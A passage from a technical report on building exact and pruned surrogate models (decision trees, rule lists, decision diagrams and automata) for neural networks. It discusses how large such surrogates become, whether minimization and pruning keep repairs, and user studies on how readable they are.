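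Part of the length comes from the algorithm. To combine lists quickly, it lets a rule use a feature only if the rule also uses every feature before it in a fixed order. If a network for adult income depended only on the last of its nine features, one rule would be enough to describe it, but the algorithm would need a rule for each of the 54,432 combinations of the first eight. Lal and Mithal acknowledge that the fixed order breaks broad rules into narrower ones, so a better order, or no fixed order, might give shorter lists that are just as exact.

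### Growing only the branches that the data reach

For larger networks, the full tree is too large to build. A single filter that scans a 28 × 28 image in 3 × 3 patches acts as 676 neurons, with up to about 10^203 patterns. For a recurrent network, the tree needs a level for every neuron at every time step, so ten neurons processing a sequence of 20 symbols require 200 levels. An automaton can reuse its states across time steps instead of adding new levels.

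The RENTT algorithm, from *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025), avoids most of this growth. It runs the network on a dataset and builds branches only for the activation patterns that occur, so the tree can't have more leaves than the dataset has examples. For the 150 flowers in the Iris dataset, the limit is 150 leaves, however large the network is.

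Monke and colleagues compared RENTT with EC-DT's code on three small classification tasks. When the number of hidden neurons doubled, EC-DT's run time grew by a factor of about 500,000 and its memory use by about 400, while RENTT's run time grew less than threefold and its memory use less than fourfold. These factors come from curves fitted to the largest networks that each program could handle. A complete tree can double in size with every added neuron, so the fitted curve may well understate EC-DT's run time and memory use on larger networks.

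RENTT still uses a lot of memory, because each node of the tree stores its own matrix of weights. Monke and colleagues estimate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden neurons would take between three and 30 minutes but need between 31 and 630 gigabytes of memory. Their workstation had 96 gigabytes. They have implemented RENTT only for fully connected networks so far, but they also work out the theory for networks that scan images or read sequences.

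The tree matches the network's outputs on every example in the dataset, but it has no path for a pattern that the data didn't contain. Suppose no past applicant to the loan network activated B and C without A. A new applicant with an income of 25 and a debt of 40 would then reach a missing branch in the tree. One can add the branch when such an input appears, but this requires the original network's weights, so one has to keep the network too. Removing only the patterns that no input can produce would make the tree exact everywhere, but Monke and colleagues expect this to take much more time and memory.

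The method is also exact only if each neuron's output consists of straight pieces, as a ReLU's does. Smooth functions such as the sigmoid have to be approximated with straight pieces, and with r pieces per neuron, m neurons allow up to r^m patterns. A closer approximation needs more pieces, so the tree grows even faster.

Monke and colleagues call the trees "too complex to understand" because each test can involve all the features. They instead use the trees to calculate how strongly each feature affects the output in each region. Some of their networks needed only one region for all the data. Such a network computes the same weighted sum for every example, so a short formula would be an exact surrogate for it on that data.

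### A refinement loop that ends in a proof

The methods so far start from the weights. A refinement loop can also reach an exact surrogate if its search for counterexamples can prove that none are left. This is possible for binarized networks, whose inputs, weights and neuron outputs take only two values, so a logical formula can describe the whole network.

The surrogate in this loop is an ordered binary decision diagram. It works like a decision tree that tests yes/no inputs in a fixed order, except that paths merge if everything after them would be the same. Its size is the number of test nodes. A diagram for ten inputs resembles an automaton that reads words of ten binary digits, so L* can be adapted to it, with nodes in place of states.

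The loop differs from methods that extract automata from recurrent networks in its equivalence query. It uses a SAT solver to search a chosen region for an input on which the network and the diagram disagree. If the solver finds one, that input becomes the next counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the diagram matches the network on every input in the region. This result doesn't depend on sampling, a distribution or a tolerated error.

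Researchers have applied this loop to networks that recognize handwritten digits. A region might consist of all images that differ from a given one in at most three pixels. If each image has 64 black-or-white pixels, the region contains 43,745 of the about 1.8 × 10^19 possible images.

*BDD4BNN* (2021) presents a framework for analysing binarized networks through decision diagrams. It describes the learning approach as limited to relatively small regions and to toy networks, for example with 64 inputs, five hidden neurons and two outputs. According to the paper, the main difficulty is generating the diagram efficiently.

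Small regions put a tighter limit on the number of nodes. A binarized neuron's output depends only on how many of its inputs match its weights. After the diagram has read 32 of the 64 pixels, this count can be anything from 0 to 32. With five neurons, the diagram may have to track five such counts, which allows up to 33^5, or about 39 million, combinations, and so as many nodes, on that level. If at most three pixels can differ from the given image, there are only 5,489 possible settings of the first 32 pixels, so the level has at most 5,489 nodes. Both figures are upper limits, and the actual diagrams may be much smaller, but only the first limit still applies when the region is extended to all images.

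A proof over a small region also doesn't show what the network does outside it. For example, a surrogate proven exact for changes to three pixels of one image may still disagree with the network when four pixels change.

### The same function in different forms

How large an exact surrogate has to be depends heavily on its form. For four simple functions of 20 yes/no inputs, we can work out the number of leaves in a tree and the number of test nodes in a decision diagram:

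| Function | Tree leaves | Diagram nodes |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 of the 20 inputs are 1 | 352,716 | 110 |
| An odd number of inputs are 1 | 1,048,576 | 39 |
| Of two 10-digit binary numbers, the first is larger (tests compare the digits in pairs) | 2,558 | 29 |
| The same, but the tests read the whole first number before the second | 10,241 | 3,059 |

The diagram is small for the first function because it only needs to count ones and zeros, and all paths with the same counts merge. The tree can't merge paths, so it has to repeat the remaining tests on each one.

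The last two rows show the effect of test order. If the diagram compares the two numbers digit by digit, starting with the largest place, it only has to keep track of whether they are equal so far. If it tests the whole first number before the second, it has to keep track of all ten digits, which takes a separate node for nearly every one of the 1,024 possible numbers. With 20 digits in each number, the first order gives a diagram with 59 nodes and the second gives one with more than three million.

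A single neuron can compute this comparison. It multiplies the digits of the first number by 512, 256, 128 and so on, multiplies the digits of the second by the negatives of those weights, and checks whether the sum is above 0. A diagram for one neuron can therefore be exponentially large if it tests the inputs in a bad order. For some other weights, even the best order gives a diagram whose size grows exponentially with the square root of the number of inputs.

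A group of trees that vote can be far smaller than a single equivalent tree. For the first function in the table, 20 trees with one test each are enough if each tree votes according to its own input and ten yes votes are enough for a yes. Murtovi, Schlüter and Steffen (2025), in *An Efficient Compilation-Based Approach to Explaining Random Forests Through Decision Trees*, turn a voting forest into a single equivalent tree by replacing each leaf of the first tree with a copy of the second, and so on through the forest. Without simplification, the 20 small trees would become one tree with 2^20 leaves, over a million. Even if each path stopped as soon as the vote was certain, the tree would have 352,716 leaves.

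Automata can be exact surrogates for ReLU networks too. In *On Challenges and Opportunities in the Translation of Deep Neural Networks*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange translate such a network into a finite automaton that represents which output the network gives for each input. They have tried the translation on binarized networks.

The functions in the table were chosen to show exponential gaps, and a trained network need not behave like any of them. Ten hidden neurons allow up to 1,024 patterns, yet EC-DT's rule sets averaged between ten and 282 rules. But neither a network's score on its task nor a small tree that matches it on the available data shows which kind of function the network has learned. For adult income, 553 rules matched training examples, while the exact list had 12,802.

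## How can a surrogate be kept small, and do the repairs survive?

Minimization shrinks a surrogate without changing any of its outputs, so every repair survives. Pruning removes parts and changes some outputs, often the ones a repair has just corrected. It therefore makes sense to try minimization first, but it only removes duplicates, so it can't shrink a surrogate that has none.

### Merging equivalent states

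Two states of an automaton are equivalent if the automaton gives the same output from both, whatever symbols come next. Partition refinement, the standard way to find equivalent states, starts by grouping as many states as possible and splits the groups until no conflicts remain.

Suppose someone has read this seven-state automaton off the hidden vectors of a network that rejects words containing 000. It starts in state A.

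| State | Output | After 0 | After 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | accept | B | C |
| B | accept | E | C |
| C | accept | D | A |
| D | accept | E | A |
| E | accept | F | A |
| F | reject | G | F |
| G | reject | F | G |

The procedure starts with two groups, the accepting states {A, B, C, D, E} and the rejecting states {F, G}. The symbol 0 leads from E to the rejecting group but from A, B, C and D to the accepting one, so E becomes its own group. Now 0 leads from B and D to E's group but from A and C to B and D, so {A, B, C, D} splits into {A, C} and {B, D}. The states within each group now lead to the same groups on both symbols, so the procedure stops. The four groups are the four states of the textbook automaton, and every word gets the same output as before.

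These splits correspond to columns in the table that L* builds. E differs from A, B, C and D after one more 0, and B and D differ from A and C after two. L* never produces redundant states, so partition refinement has nothing to merge in its automata. The automaton for the network that accepts 0001 therefore stays at nine states, and the counting network's stays at 118.

Automata extracted directly from hidden vectors often contain many duplicate states. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, trained recurrent networks on the seven Tomita grammars and turned each into a finite machine. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a vector and then reconstructs it. Its middle layer had 8 or 16 units that could only output −1, 0 or 1, so it turned every hidden vector into a short code. They then inserted the autoencoder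 into the recurrent network, ran the combined network, and made each code that occurred a state.

| Language | Units in the middle layer | States before | States after | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No 000 | 8 | 17 | 4 | 100% |
| No 000 | 16 | 18 | 4 | 100% |
| Even number of 0s and even number of 1s | 8 | 192 | 115 | 96% |
| Even number of 0s and even number of 1s | 16 | 316 | 4 | 100% |
| Numbers of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of 3 | 8 | 100 | 12 | 98% |
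| Numbers of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of 3 | 16 | 518 | 11 | 99% |

Minimization left the accuracy unchanged in every case. For the language with even numbers of both symbols, the 316-state machine shrank to the four states that the language needs, but the 192-state machine shrank only to 115. The 192-state machine misclassified 4% of the test words, and minimization preserves wrong outputs. A machine's size before minimization is therefore a poor predictor of how small it can become.

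Koul and colleagues also extracted machines from networks that play Atari video games. Minimization reduced one Pong machine from 380 states to four, and it kept the perfect score of 21. It reduced a Breakout machine from 1,898 states to eight, which scored 423, while the original network scored 773. This loss arose because the autoencoder reconstructed some rare situations badly, not because of minimization, since the larger machine also scored 423. For example, the player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board, and the machine never did. This action is needed only a few times in a game, so a machine can miss it and still agree with the network almost all the time.

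The Atari machines also have missing transitions, because Koul and colleagues build them only from transitions that occurred in recorded runs. For a machine with 380 states and 374 different observations, the runs cover only some of the roughly 142,000 possible combinations of the two. To minimize the machines, they use a 1959 algorithm by Paull and Unger that was designed for machines with missing transitions. It can merge two states unless the recorded transitions put them in conflict, and a state with few recorded transitions rarely conflicts with another. The minimized machine gives the same outputs as the larger one on the recorded runs, but on other sequences it may give outputs that neither the larger machine nor the network produced.

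### The smallest machine may be harder to read

In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) tried to work out what the states in such small machines meant and found it very difficult. They show four Pong frames that a person would see as different situations but that all lead to the same state of a minimal machine. The algorithm merges states based only on their outputs and transitions, so it can combine situations that mean different things to a player.

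They therefore start from the large machine and simplify the drawing. A chain of states in which only one thing can happen next becomes a single arrow labelled with the chain's length. Several arrows between the same two states become one, and loops that the machine runs through only once become part of a chain. These changes don't affect the machine's behavior. The states that remain are the decision points, where the next state depends on what the network observes.

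One Pong machine with hundreds of states had only one decision point left. The machine passed through it once per round and then entered one of three loops. The observations that led to different loops looked almost identical, but the machine was responding to a very slight difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds.

To find out whether such a decision matters, Danesh and colleagues remove branches one at a time, starting with the least used. They send the machine down the most frequent branch instead and play the game again. If the score doesn't drop by more than a set amount, the branch stays out. The table shows the number of states, with decision points in brackets:

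| Task | Original machine | After removing branches | Minimal machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 630 (5) | 546 (0) | 4 (3) |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 (102) | 1,314 (0) | 30 (30) |
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | 12 (9) | 4 (2) | 3 (3) |
| Lunar Lander | 1,389 (249) | 1,321 (230) | 19 (19) |

For all seven Atari games, no decision points remained and the scores did not fall. The Space Invaders machine with 1,314 states can be explained in one sentence, because it plays a fixed sequence of moves and ignores the screen. The minimal machine has 30 states, all of them decision points. It is simpler by state count, but it is harder to see from it that the game can be played without using the screen.

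The evidence that these machines are easier to read is the researchers' own experience with them. Their method also worked less well in games where the same moves can have different results. The Lunar Lander machine kept 230 decision points, and the machines for Atari games with added randomness had large numbers of states, most of which different runs didn't share.

Removing branches preserves the score but makes the machine less faithful to the network. In Pong, the network responds to the ball's position, so a machine without that decision point will disagree with the network in some rounds. The pruned machine is therefore more useful for understanding what the game requires than what the network does.

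The scores also support the suspicion that minimization fills gaps with invented transitions. The minimal machines scored the same as the originals in the Atari games, where runs repeat exactly. In Lunar Lander, where runs vary, the score fell from 204.9 to 147 in one case and from 180.4 to 165 in another. Some of the drop may be chance, but minimization should not systematically lower the score if it changes no outputs.

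### Pruning brings counterexamples back

Pruning needs a rule for deciding which parts are worth keeping. For trees, it is usually a price per leaf, like the one that limited the staircase on the diagonal to 22 leaves. The best tree is the one with the smallest value of

disagreement + α × number of leaves

Pruning minimizes disagreement, which is one minus fidelity, plus α times the number of leaves. Suppose a repair adds one leaf and corrects the output for 0.05% of inputs. The leaf lowers disagreement by 0.0005 and raises the second term by α, so pruning removes it unless α is below 0.0005. With α = 0.001, the tree returns to its size before the repair, and the input that prompted the repair becomes a counterexample again.

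Some repairs add several leaves, which have to be considered together when pruning. In the loan example, the tree needed four extra leaves to isolate a refused group with incomes between 60 and 62 and debts between 10 and 12. Only the last of the four tests changes any output. Removing that test alone adds 0.08 points of disagreement and saves one leaf, while removing all four saves four leaves with no further disagreement. Cost-complexity pruning, the standard method for this objective, calculates the disagreement added per leaf saved for every subtree and removes the subtree with the lowest value first. Here it removes the whole repair as soon as α exceeds 0.0002.

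In practice one estimates the disagreement from a sample, so whether a repair survives depends partly on chance. If a leaf covers 0.05% of inputs, a sample of 1,000 has a 61% chance of containing none of them. The leaf then appears useless, and any positive α removes it. If the sample contains one input from the leaf, the leaf appears to correct 0.1% of all inputs and survives at α = 0.0005.

A loop that prunes after every repair can also repeat the same repair indefinitely. With α = 0.001, the search finds a refused applicant with an income of 61 and a debt of 11, the repair adds four leaves, pruning removes them, and the search finds the same applicant again. Keeping a list of known exceptions for the search to skip can prevent this. The list can then accompany the small tree, and a similar list could accompany the counting network's automaton.

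Another way is to add each counterexample to the data that pruning uses. Suppose eight of the 10,000 applicants in the data belong to the refused group. Four leaves have to correct more than 0.4% of the data to survive at α = 0.001. If each round adds another copy of the same applicant, the leaves survive after 33 rounds. By then, the group makes up 0.41% of the data instead of 0.08%, so the disagreement measured on this data no longer describes the lender's applicants.

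The guarantee from Angluin's sampling rule covers only the surrogate that passed the test, so the test has to come after pruning. An automaton with no missing transitions can be minimized after the test without retesting, because minimization doesn't change its outputs.

### Trustee: repair, then keep the largest branches

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, combined a repair loop with pruning. Their system, Trustee, extracts a decision tree from any trained classifier. In each round, it draws a random sample of the training data (30% by default), labels it with the classifier's outputs, and splits it in two. It fits a tree to one part and tests it on the other. It then adds the test inputs on which the tree and classifier disagree back to the training data, with the classifier's labels, so later rounds are more likely to draw them.

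After 50 rounds, Trustee takes the tree with the highest fidelity and prunes it. It ranks the branches (paths from the root to a leaf) by how many inputs they classify and keeps the top k. It runs this whole process ten times and returns the pruned tree that agrees most with the other nine.

Top-k pruning lets the user control size directly, whereas α affects it only indirectly. But top-k pruning ranks branches by how many inputs they cover, regardless of how much fidelity they add. In the exact four-leaf tree for the loan network, the branches cover 56%, 27%, 14% and 3% of applicants. With k = 3, pruning removes the branch for low incomes with a debt of at most 5, which the loop added in its last repair.

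Jacobs and colleagues accept this loss. They argue that the small branches often reflect decisions overfitted to the training data, and that an auditor can ignore them when looking for a classifier's main flaws. That is reasonable for an auditor who suspects a classifier relies on something it shouldn't, but one looking for rare errors would need the discarded branches. For instance, Lal and Mithal's shortened list for the nursery data was far less faithful on the network's errors than overall.

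Trustee refits its tree in every round instead of patching the old one. Feeding disagreements back into the pool made large trees smaller. In a test on network traffic with 13 kinds of attack, where the largest tree had 1,491 nodes, the feedback cut tree size by roughly 20% and raised fidelity by two to three percent. The feedback was unnecessary for two smaller problems, with trees of at most 7 and 47 nodes.

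On the same attack data, Jacobs and colleagues compared top-k pruning with cost-complexity pruning and with limits on leaves or depth. The depth limit did worst. Top-k and cost-complexity pruning, which both prune a finished tree, did slightly better than the leaf limit, especially at a fidelity of 0.9 or more, and hardly differed from each other.

#### What the pruned trees exposed

The attack data came from a public collection of recorded traffic, and the classifier was a random forest. The full tree had 899 nodes. With k = 3, the tree first tested whether the largest packet from the server exceeded about 12,000 bytes. If it did, the tree output "Heartbleed", an attack that tricks a server into sending parts of its memory. The other two branches identified attacks on two login services by their port numbers.

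Jacobs and colleagues report a fidelity of 0.99 for this case, but that figure is unlikely to apply to the three-branch tree. After they balanced the data, each of the 14 classes (13 attacks and normal traffic) made up about 7% of it, so three branches cover about 21%. The three-branch tree is an excerpt from a faithful surrogate and has no output for most of the traffic.

The excerpt still led to a real flaw. When Jacobs and colleagues removed the packet-size feature, the total time between the server's packets identified the Heartbleed attacks almost as well. The attackers in the recordings had never closed their connections, which made both values unusually high. When Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks that closed the connection afterwards, the forest detected none of them.

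These new attacks had packets of a similar size to the old ones, so the pruned tree's first test would presumably have labelled them all as Heartbleed. The tree led the researchers to the right data, but its predictions would have been wrong for the attacks that exposed the flaw.

Something similar happened with a neural network that reads the first 784 bytes of a recording to distinguish VPN traffic, which is encrypted and routed through another server, from ordinary traffic. Trustee extracted a tree with four leaves and three tests, each checking a single byte. The tree matched the network on all test cases, so it needed no pruning. The recordings of ordinary traffic began with a header that about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked, so the same byte position held different kinds of information in the two classes.

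To check the tree, Jacobs and colleagues changed the three bytes in the VPN recordings to look like ordinary traffic. The tree would have misclassified all the altered recordings, but the network's F1 score stayed at 0.955 because it could use other shortcuts. Nearly every altered recording was therefore a counterexample to a tree that had matched the network perfectly on the original test data. The network's F1 score dropped to 0.398, with accuracy about the same as random guessing, only when the researchers altered the first 128 bytes.

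In a third case, an attack detector with 4,480 bit-level features had an F1 score of 0.999. The four largest branches of the surrogate tree relied on a counter that limits how far a packet can travel. In the training data, attacks came from outside the network and normal traffic from inside, so the counter's value was enough to distinguish them. On real traffic from a university campus, the detector's average F1 score was 0.282, and it missed all 1,344 attempts to overload a server.

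In all three cases, a few branches were enough to raise a suspicion, but confirming it took experts, new data and further tests. The choice of branches can also vary from run to run. When Jacobs and colleagues extracted 50 trees from the random forest, each pruned to ten branches, most agreed closely with the others, but a few had a mean agreement of only about 80%.

### Dropping states from a weighted automaton

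Automata that accept or reject are hard to prune because merging two different states flips some outputs. A weighted automaton outputs a number for each word, such as its probability, so a smaller one can be slightly wrong and still useful. With n states, it keeps a list of n numbers. For each symbol it reads, it multiplies this list by that symbol's fixed n × n matrix, and the output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final list.

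The theory for shrinking such automata uses the Hankel matrix, which has a row for every beginning of a word and a column for every ending. Each entry is the automaton's output on that beginning joined to that ending, so the matrix resembles an infinite L* table with numbers as entries. L* needs a state for every distinct row, but a weighted automaton needs only as many states as the rank of the matrix, because it can produce any other row by adding up multiples of the rows it has.

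A singular value decomposition writes the matrix as a sum of rank-one layers, each with a singular value (σ₀ ≥ σ₁ ≥ σ₂ and so on) that measures how much it contributes. Keeping the k largest layers gives the closest possible matrix of rank k. Its error in the spectral norm (the most a matrix can stretch a vector of length one) is σₖ, the largest singular value left out.

Suppose a network gives the probability that a borrower's run of missed payments lasts exactly k months. In each month, 99% of borrowers have a one-in-two chance of ending the run, and the other 1% have a one-in-ten chance:

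f(k) = 0.495 × 0.5^k + 0.001 × 0.9^k

An exact weighted automaton needs two states, one for each group. The singular values are 0.662 and 0.0028, so some one-state automaton has a spectral-norm error of only 0.0028. No entry of a matrix can exceed its spectral norm, so each probability is off by at most 0.0028.

But the one-state automaton has to multiply the probability by the same factor every month, about one half here. It gives a 20-month run a probability of about one in 1.8 million, when the true figure is about one in 8,200. Dropping the small singular value has removed the slow-paying group, just as pruning removes a small leaf. The error bound is correct, but a lender who relied on the smaller automaton would greatly underestimate the chance of long runs.

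Truncating the Hankel matrix directly can also produce a matrix that no automaton matches, as *Optimal Approximate Minimization of One-Letter Weighted Finite Automata* (2023) shows with a 3 × 3 example. In a Hankel matrix, the entries for "a" followed by "bc" and "ab" followed by "c" must be the same, since both spell "abc". After truncation they generally differ, but an automaton gives each word only one output.

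*A Canonical Form for Weighted Automata and Applications to Approximate Minimization* (2015) avoids this by working on the automaton itself. It rewrites the automaton in a standard form based on the decomposition, then truncates that form to shrink the automaton with a controlled error. *Singular Value Automata and Approximate Minimization* (2017) develops the approach for automata whose squared outputs have a finite sum over all words. That condition excludes most accept-or-reject automata in this report, because they output 1 for infinitely many words.

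For alphabets with one letter, a result known as AAK theory does better, since it finds the Hankel matrix of rank k with the smallest possible error, σₖ. To apply this to a network, one can run it only on words up to some length n. According to *Extracting Weighted Automata for Approximate Minimization in Language Modelling* (2021), the error of the resulting automaton then satisfies

σₖ ≤ error ≤ σₖ + 2 × (1 − (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(n)))

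The expression in the outer brackets is the probability of words longer than n, on which the method never runs the network. In the loan example, running the network on words up to length n = 20 guarantees an error of at most 0.0050, and n = 50 lowers this bound to 0.0029.

This is a stronger guarantee than tree pruning offers, but fewer states don't necessarily make a weighted automaton readable. All its states are active at once, each with its own number, so a reader can't follow a word from one state to the next.

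### Deciding when to stop

Ending the loop early can also keep a surrogate small. Weiss and colleagues used time limits, which make the final size depend on the speed of the computer and the network. Jacobs and colleagues compared the stopping rules of several tree extractors. Extractors that cap the number of nodes, such as TREPAN, guarantee a small tree but may miss important rules, while those that cap the number of rounds, such as VIPER, usually reach high fidelity but produce trees that are hard to read. With any of these limits, keeping the earlier surrogates helps, because a later one can be much larger without being more useful, as with the counting network.

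A penalty per leaf can also be used to decide when to stop growing the tree, by stopping when the next leaf would raise fidelity by less than α. This can stop too soon. Suppose the loan network refuses applicants with incomes between 60 and 70 and debts between 10 and 20, who make up 2% of all applicants. Isolating them takes four tests, which add four leaves. At α = 0.001, these leaves are worth adding, because they raise fidelity by 0.02 and their total penalty is only 0.004. But the first three tests gain nothing by themselves, because "approve" remains the best output on both sides of each. A loop that looks one leaf ahead would never reach the fourth test. Growing the full tree and pruning it afterwards avoids this, but requires building a large tree first.

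A third possibility is to start with the simplest surrogate and add detail only when it fails a test. Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, applied this to written explanations of formulas found by symbolic regression, which searches for an equation that fits a dataset. One language model describes the formula in words, and another tries to reconstruct the formula from the description. A program then compares the two formulas on 200 inputs. If their outputs differ on any input by more than 2% of the data's standard deviation, the first model writes a new description at the next level of detail.

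There were five levels, from a general statement of trends to a full explanation of every term. Of 250 runs on five datasets, 210 (84.0%) passed at some level:

| Level | What the description should cover | Runs that passed here |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | overall trend | 10 |
| 1 | each term and its direction | 133 |
| 2 | relative size of the effects | 33 |
| 3 | curves and interactions | 23 |
| 4 | full mathematical account | 11 |

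Most runs stopped at the second-lowest level of detail, so always asking for full detail would have produced longer texts than necessary. Each new description replaces the old one, and the process has at most five steps, so the explanation can't accumulate patches.

The levels are a rough measure of size, though. Nobody could recover the coefficients to within 2% from a text that gave only each term and its direction, so the descriptions that passed at level 1 for formulas with several coefficients must have contained numbers that level 1 didn't require. Chance also played a large part. On four of the five datasets, the level needed varied more between repeated attempts at the same formula than between formulas. The correlation between a formula's size and the level it needed was only 0.28.

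The test is also easier than most in this report, because the formulas had only three to 17 nodes (operators, variables and constants) and a person could have read many of them directly. Mayrhuber and colleagues used only one language model, Llama 3 8B, in both roles. They haven't tested whether people understand the descriptions, and list this as future work. A description can pass because a language model can decode it, even if a person couldn't use it.

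### Training the network to suit a small tree

All these methods take the network as given, but it can also be trained to be easier to imitate. In *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) add a training penalty for networks that need a large decision tree to imitate them. At intervals during training, they fit a tree to the network's outputs and measure its average path length, which is the average number of tests an input goes through.

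Handling exceptions can increase a tree's number of leaves proportionally more than its average path length. The three-leaf loan tree has an average path length of 1.7, since every applicant takes the first test and 70% take the second. Isolating the small refused group increases the number of leaves to seven but raises the average path length only to about 2.5, because few applicants reach the lowest tests.

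Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps, but a tree's path length can't be used directly to choose the direction of those steps. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second small network to predict the path length from the weights, and use its predictions as the penalty. They also prune each tree before measuring it, removing any subtree that makes no difference on separate validation data. Otherwise, subtrees that repeat their parent's output would make the path length vary even when the tree's predictions stayed the same.

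A single tree for all inputs may force the network to become too simple. Wu and colleagues let experts divide the inputs into regions, such as patients at different levels of risk, and fit a separate tree to each. Penalizing the sum of the path lengths tends to flatten the simple regions completely while the difficult ones stay complex, so Wu and colleagues mainly penalize the most complex regions.

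On an artificial problem with five regions and only 250 noisy training points, a network trained without a penalty was right 83.0% of the time and had an average path length of 17.9. A penalty on one global tree gave 84.5% accuracy and a path length of 6.3, while the regional penalty gave 93.1% and 8.2. The penalties improved accuracy here by keeping the network from fitting the noise, which left fewer exceptions for a refinement loop to copy.

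Even so, on six datasets, including records from intensive care and HIV treatment, the trees agreed with their networks on only 87.6% to 91.0% of inputs. Wu and colleagues regard perfect agreement as undesirable, because the network would then have no advantage over the tree. A stronger penalty brings agreement close to 100% but lowers accuracy. An intensive care doctor who looked at the trees confirmed that one predicting ventilator use relied on a sensible factor, the patient's mental status.

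At a fidelity of 90%, the network and the tree give different predictions for one patient in ten, so a refinement loop on this network would start finding counterexamples immediately. The penalty also can't help with a network already in use. Retraining would produce a new network with a smaller surrogate, but an auditor would learn nothing from it about the original network, which made the earlier decisions.

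## At what size do people stop being able to use a surrogate?

Wu and colleagues penalized networks for the number of tests an average input goes through in the surrogate tree, not for the tree's number of leaves. This helps a reader trace single decisions, but it helps much less with understanding how the whole tree behaves, because a tree with short paths can still have many leaves. The size at which a surrogate becomes unusable therefore depends on what the reader uses it for.

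### Reading one path and reading the whole tree

A reader might want to predict the surrogate's output for one input, find out what would change that output, or describe the surrogate's overall behavior. In a balanced tree, where all paths are equally long, the work grows very differently for each:

| Leaves | Tests to predict one output | Tests to check one change to the input | Tests in the whole tree |
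|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | up to 8 | 15 |
| 128 | 7 | up to 14 | 127 |
| 1,024 | 10 | up to 20 | 1,023 |

Doubling the tree adds one test to each path but doubles the work of reading the whole tree. A question about changing an applicant's details may require reading one more path or the whole tree. To check whether a refused applicant would be approved with $10,000 less debt, the reader follows a second path. To find the smallest change that would get the applicant approved, the reader may have to search the whole tree, because the nearest "approve" leaf can be on a distant branch.

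Mistakes add up in the same way. A reader who misreads one test in 200 would follow a path of ten tests correctly 95% of the time, but would read all 1,023 tests correctly 0.6% of the time.

Tracing one input is easiest in a balanced tree. A rule list is like a tree with a single long branch. If it has 1,000 leaves and an input is equally likely to end in any of them, tracing that input takes about 500 tests on average. In an automaton, the number of steps depends only on the length of the word. Checking that the counting network's 118-state automaton accepts blw11 takes five steps, but working out which other words it accepts means studying 3,658 transitions.

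### What people can do with a small tree

*What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) is the most detailed user study of tree size. It used 11 trees with 3 to 11 leaves that sort animals into classes such as bird and fish by features such as feathers or fins. Of the 69 participants, 17 did only the first task. The 52 who answered all 98 questions were 26 computer science students, 19 people with doctorates in data mining, and seven other IT specialists.

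Four of the tasks had right and wrong answers:

| Task | Correct answers | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal with the tree | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Say which features would have to change, or stay the same, for an animal to get a given different class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Find the unusual property of a few members of a class | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

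The last task comes closest to describing the whole tree, since readers had to scan most of it. More than a quarter of the answers were wrong, although no tree in that task had more than 11 leaves. Some of the gap between tasks may have other causes. The last task had only eight questions, on specially built trees, and the third took longer partly because readers had to click for every level of the path.

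Piltaver and colleagues then varied one property at a time. The most important was question depth, their term for the depth of the deepest leaf a reader needs to answer the question. In the classification task, deeper questions took significantly longer to answer in 13 of 18 comparisons, and participants rated them as harder in 16. The number of leaves mattered only when the question wasn't trivial, and its influence came closer to that of question depth in tasks that required reading more of the tree. One would expect this pattern if difficulty depends on how many tests a reader has to work through.

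Question depth had no effect on accuracy in the classification task, and the small declines in the other three tasks were not statistically significant. Depth could still reduce accuracy by an amount that a study of this size could easily miss. If people made one slip in every 200 tests, accuracy would fall only from 99.5% on a path of one test to 96.6% on a path of seven.

Readers' experience also mattered. The data-mining experts got 96% right on the third task and 89% on the last, while the students got 83% and 64%. The students had all taken at least an introductory course in data mining, so people who have never seen a decision tree would probably do worse.

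### A larger tree can be easier than a shorter list

Size doesn't predict difficulty well across different kinds of surrogate. Bastani and colleagues tested 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning on two surrogates of their diabetes forest, a tree with 31 nodes and a much shorter rule list. The students answered five questions about each and could skip any they couldn't work out in a minute or two. They did significantly better with the tree.

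One question asked which group of patients would lower their risk by stopping smoking. With the tree, 91% answered correctly, but only 65% did with the rule list, because they had to notice that just the first three lines applied to patients taking arthritis medication. A reader has to take the first five rules in a list into account to know whom the sixth affects.

However, Bastani and colleagues drew the tree as a diagram but printed the rule list as program code, so some of the tree's advantage may come from the drawing. They also compared a 15-node tree for the cart-pole controller with a decision set and found no significant difference. They didn't test people on the same kind of surrogate at several sizes, so their results don't establish where a tree becomes too large.

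It does show that readers can learn something from one part of a tree without understanding all of it. For patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the 31-node diabetes tree predicted a low risk if they had any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician knew of no medical link and suggested that these patients had been to a doctor, who may have advised them on their diabetes risk. The data fitted this explanation. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, those with no previous doctor visits had a higher risk than those with one.

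Tables may be easier still. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared the three formats on a problem with two classes. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the participants were business students who had never used any of the formats. They classified cases, checked statements against a model, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables in which every case matches exactly one entry.

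The third of those tasks is similar to working out how a repaired surrogate differs from the old one. But tables may lose their advantage as the surrogate grows. A table with ten yes/no conditions can need 1,024 entries, and unless they are sorted, the reader has no short path to the right one like the path through a balanced tree.

### A gradual decline, as far as anyone has tested

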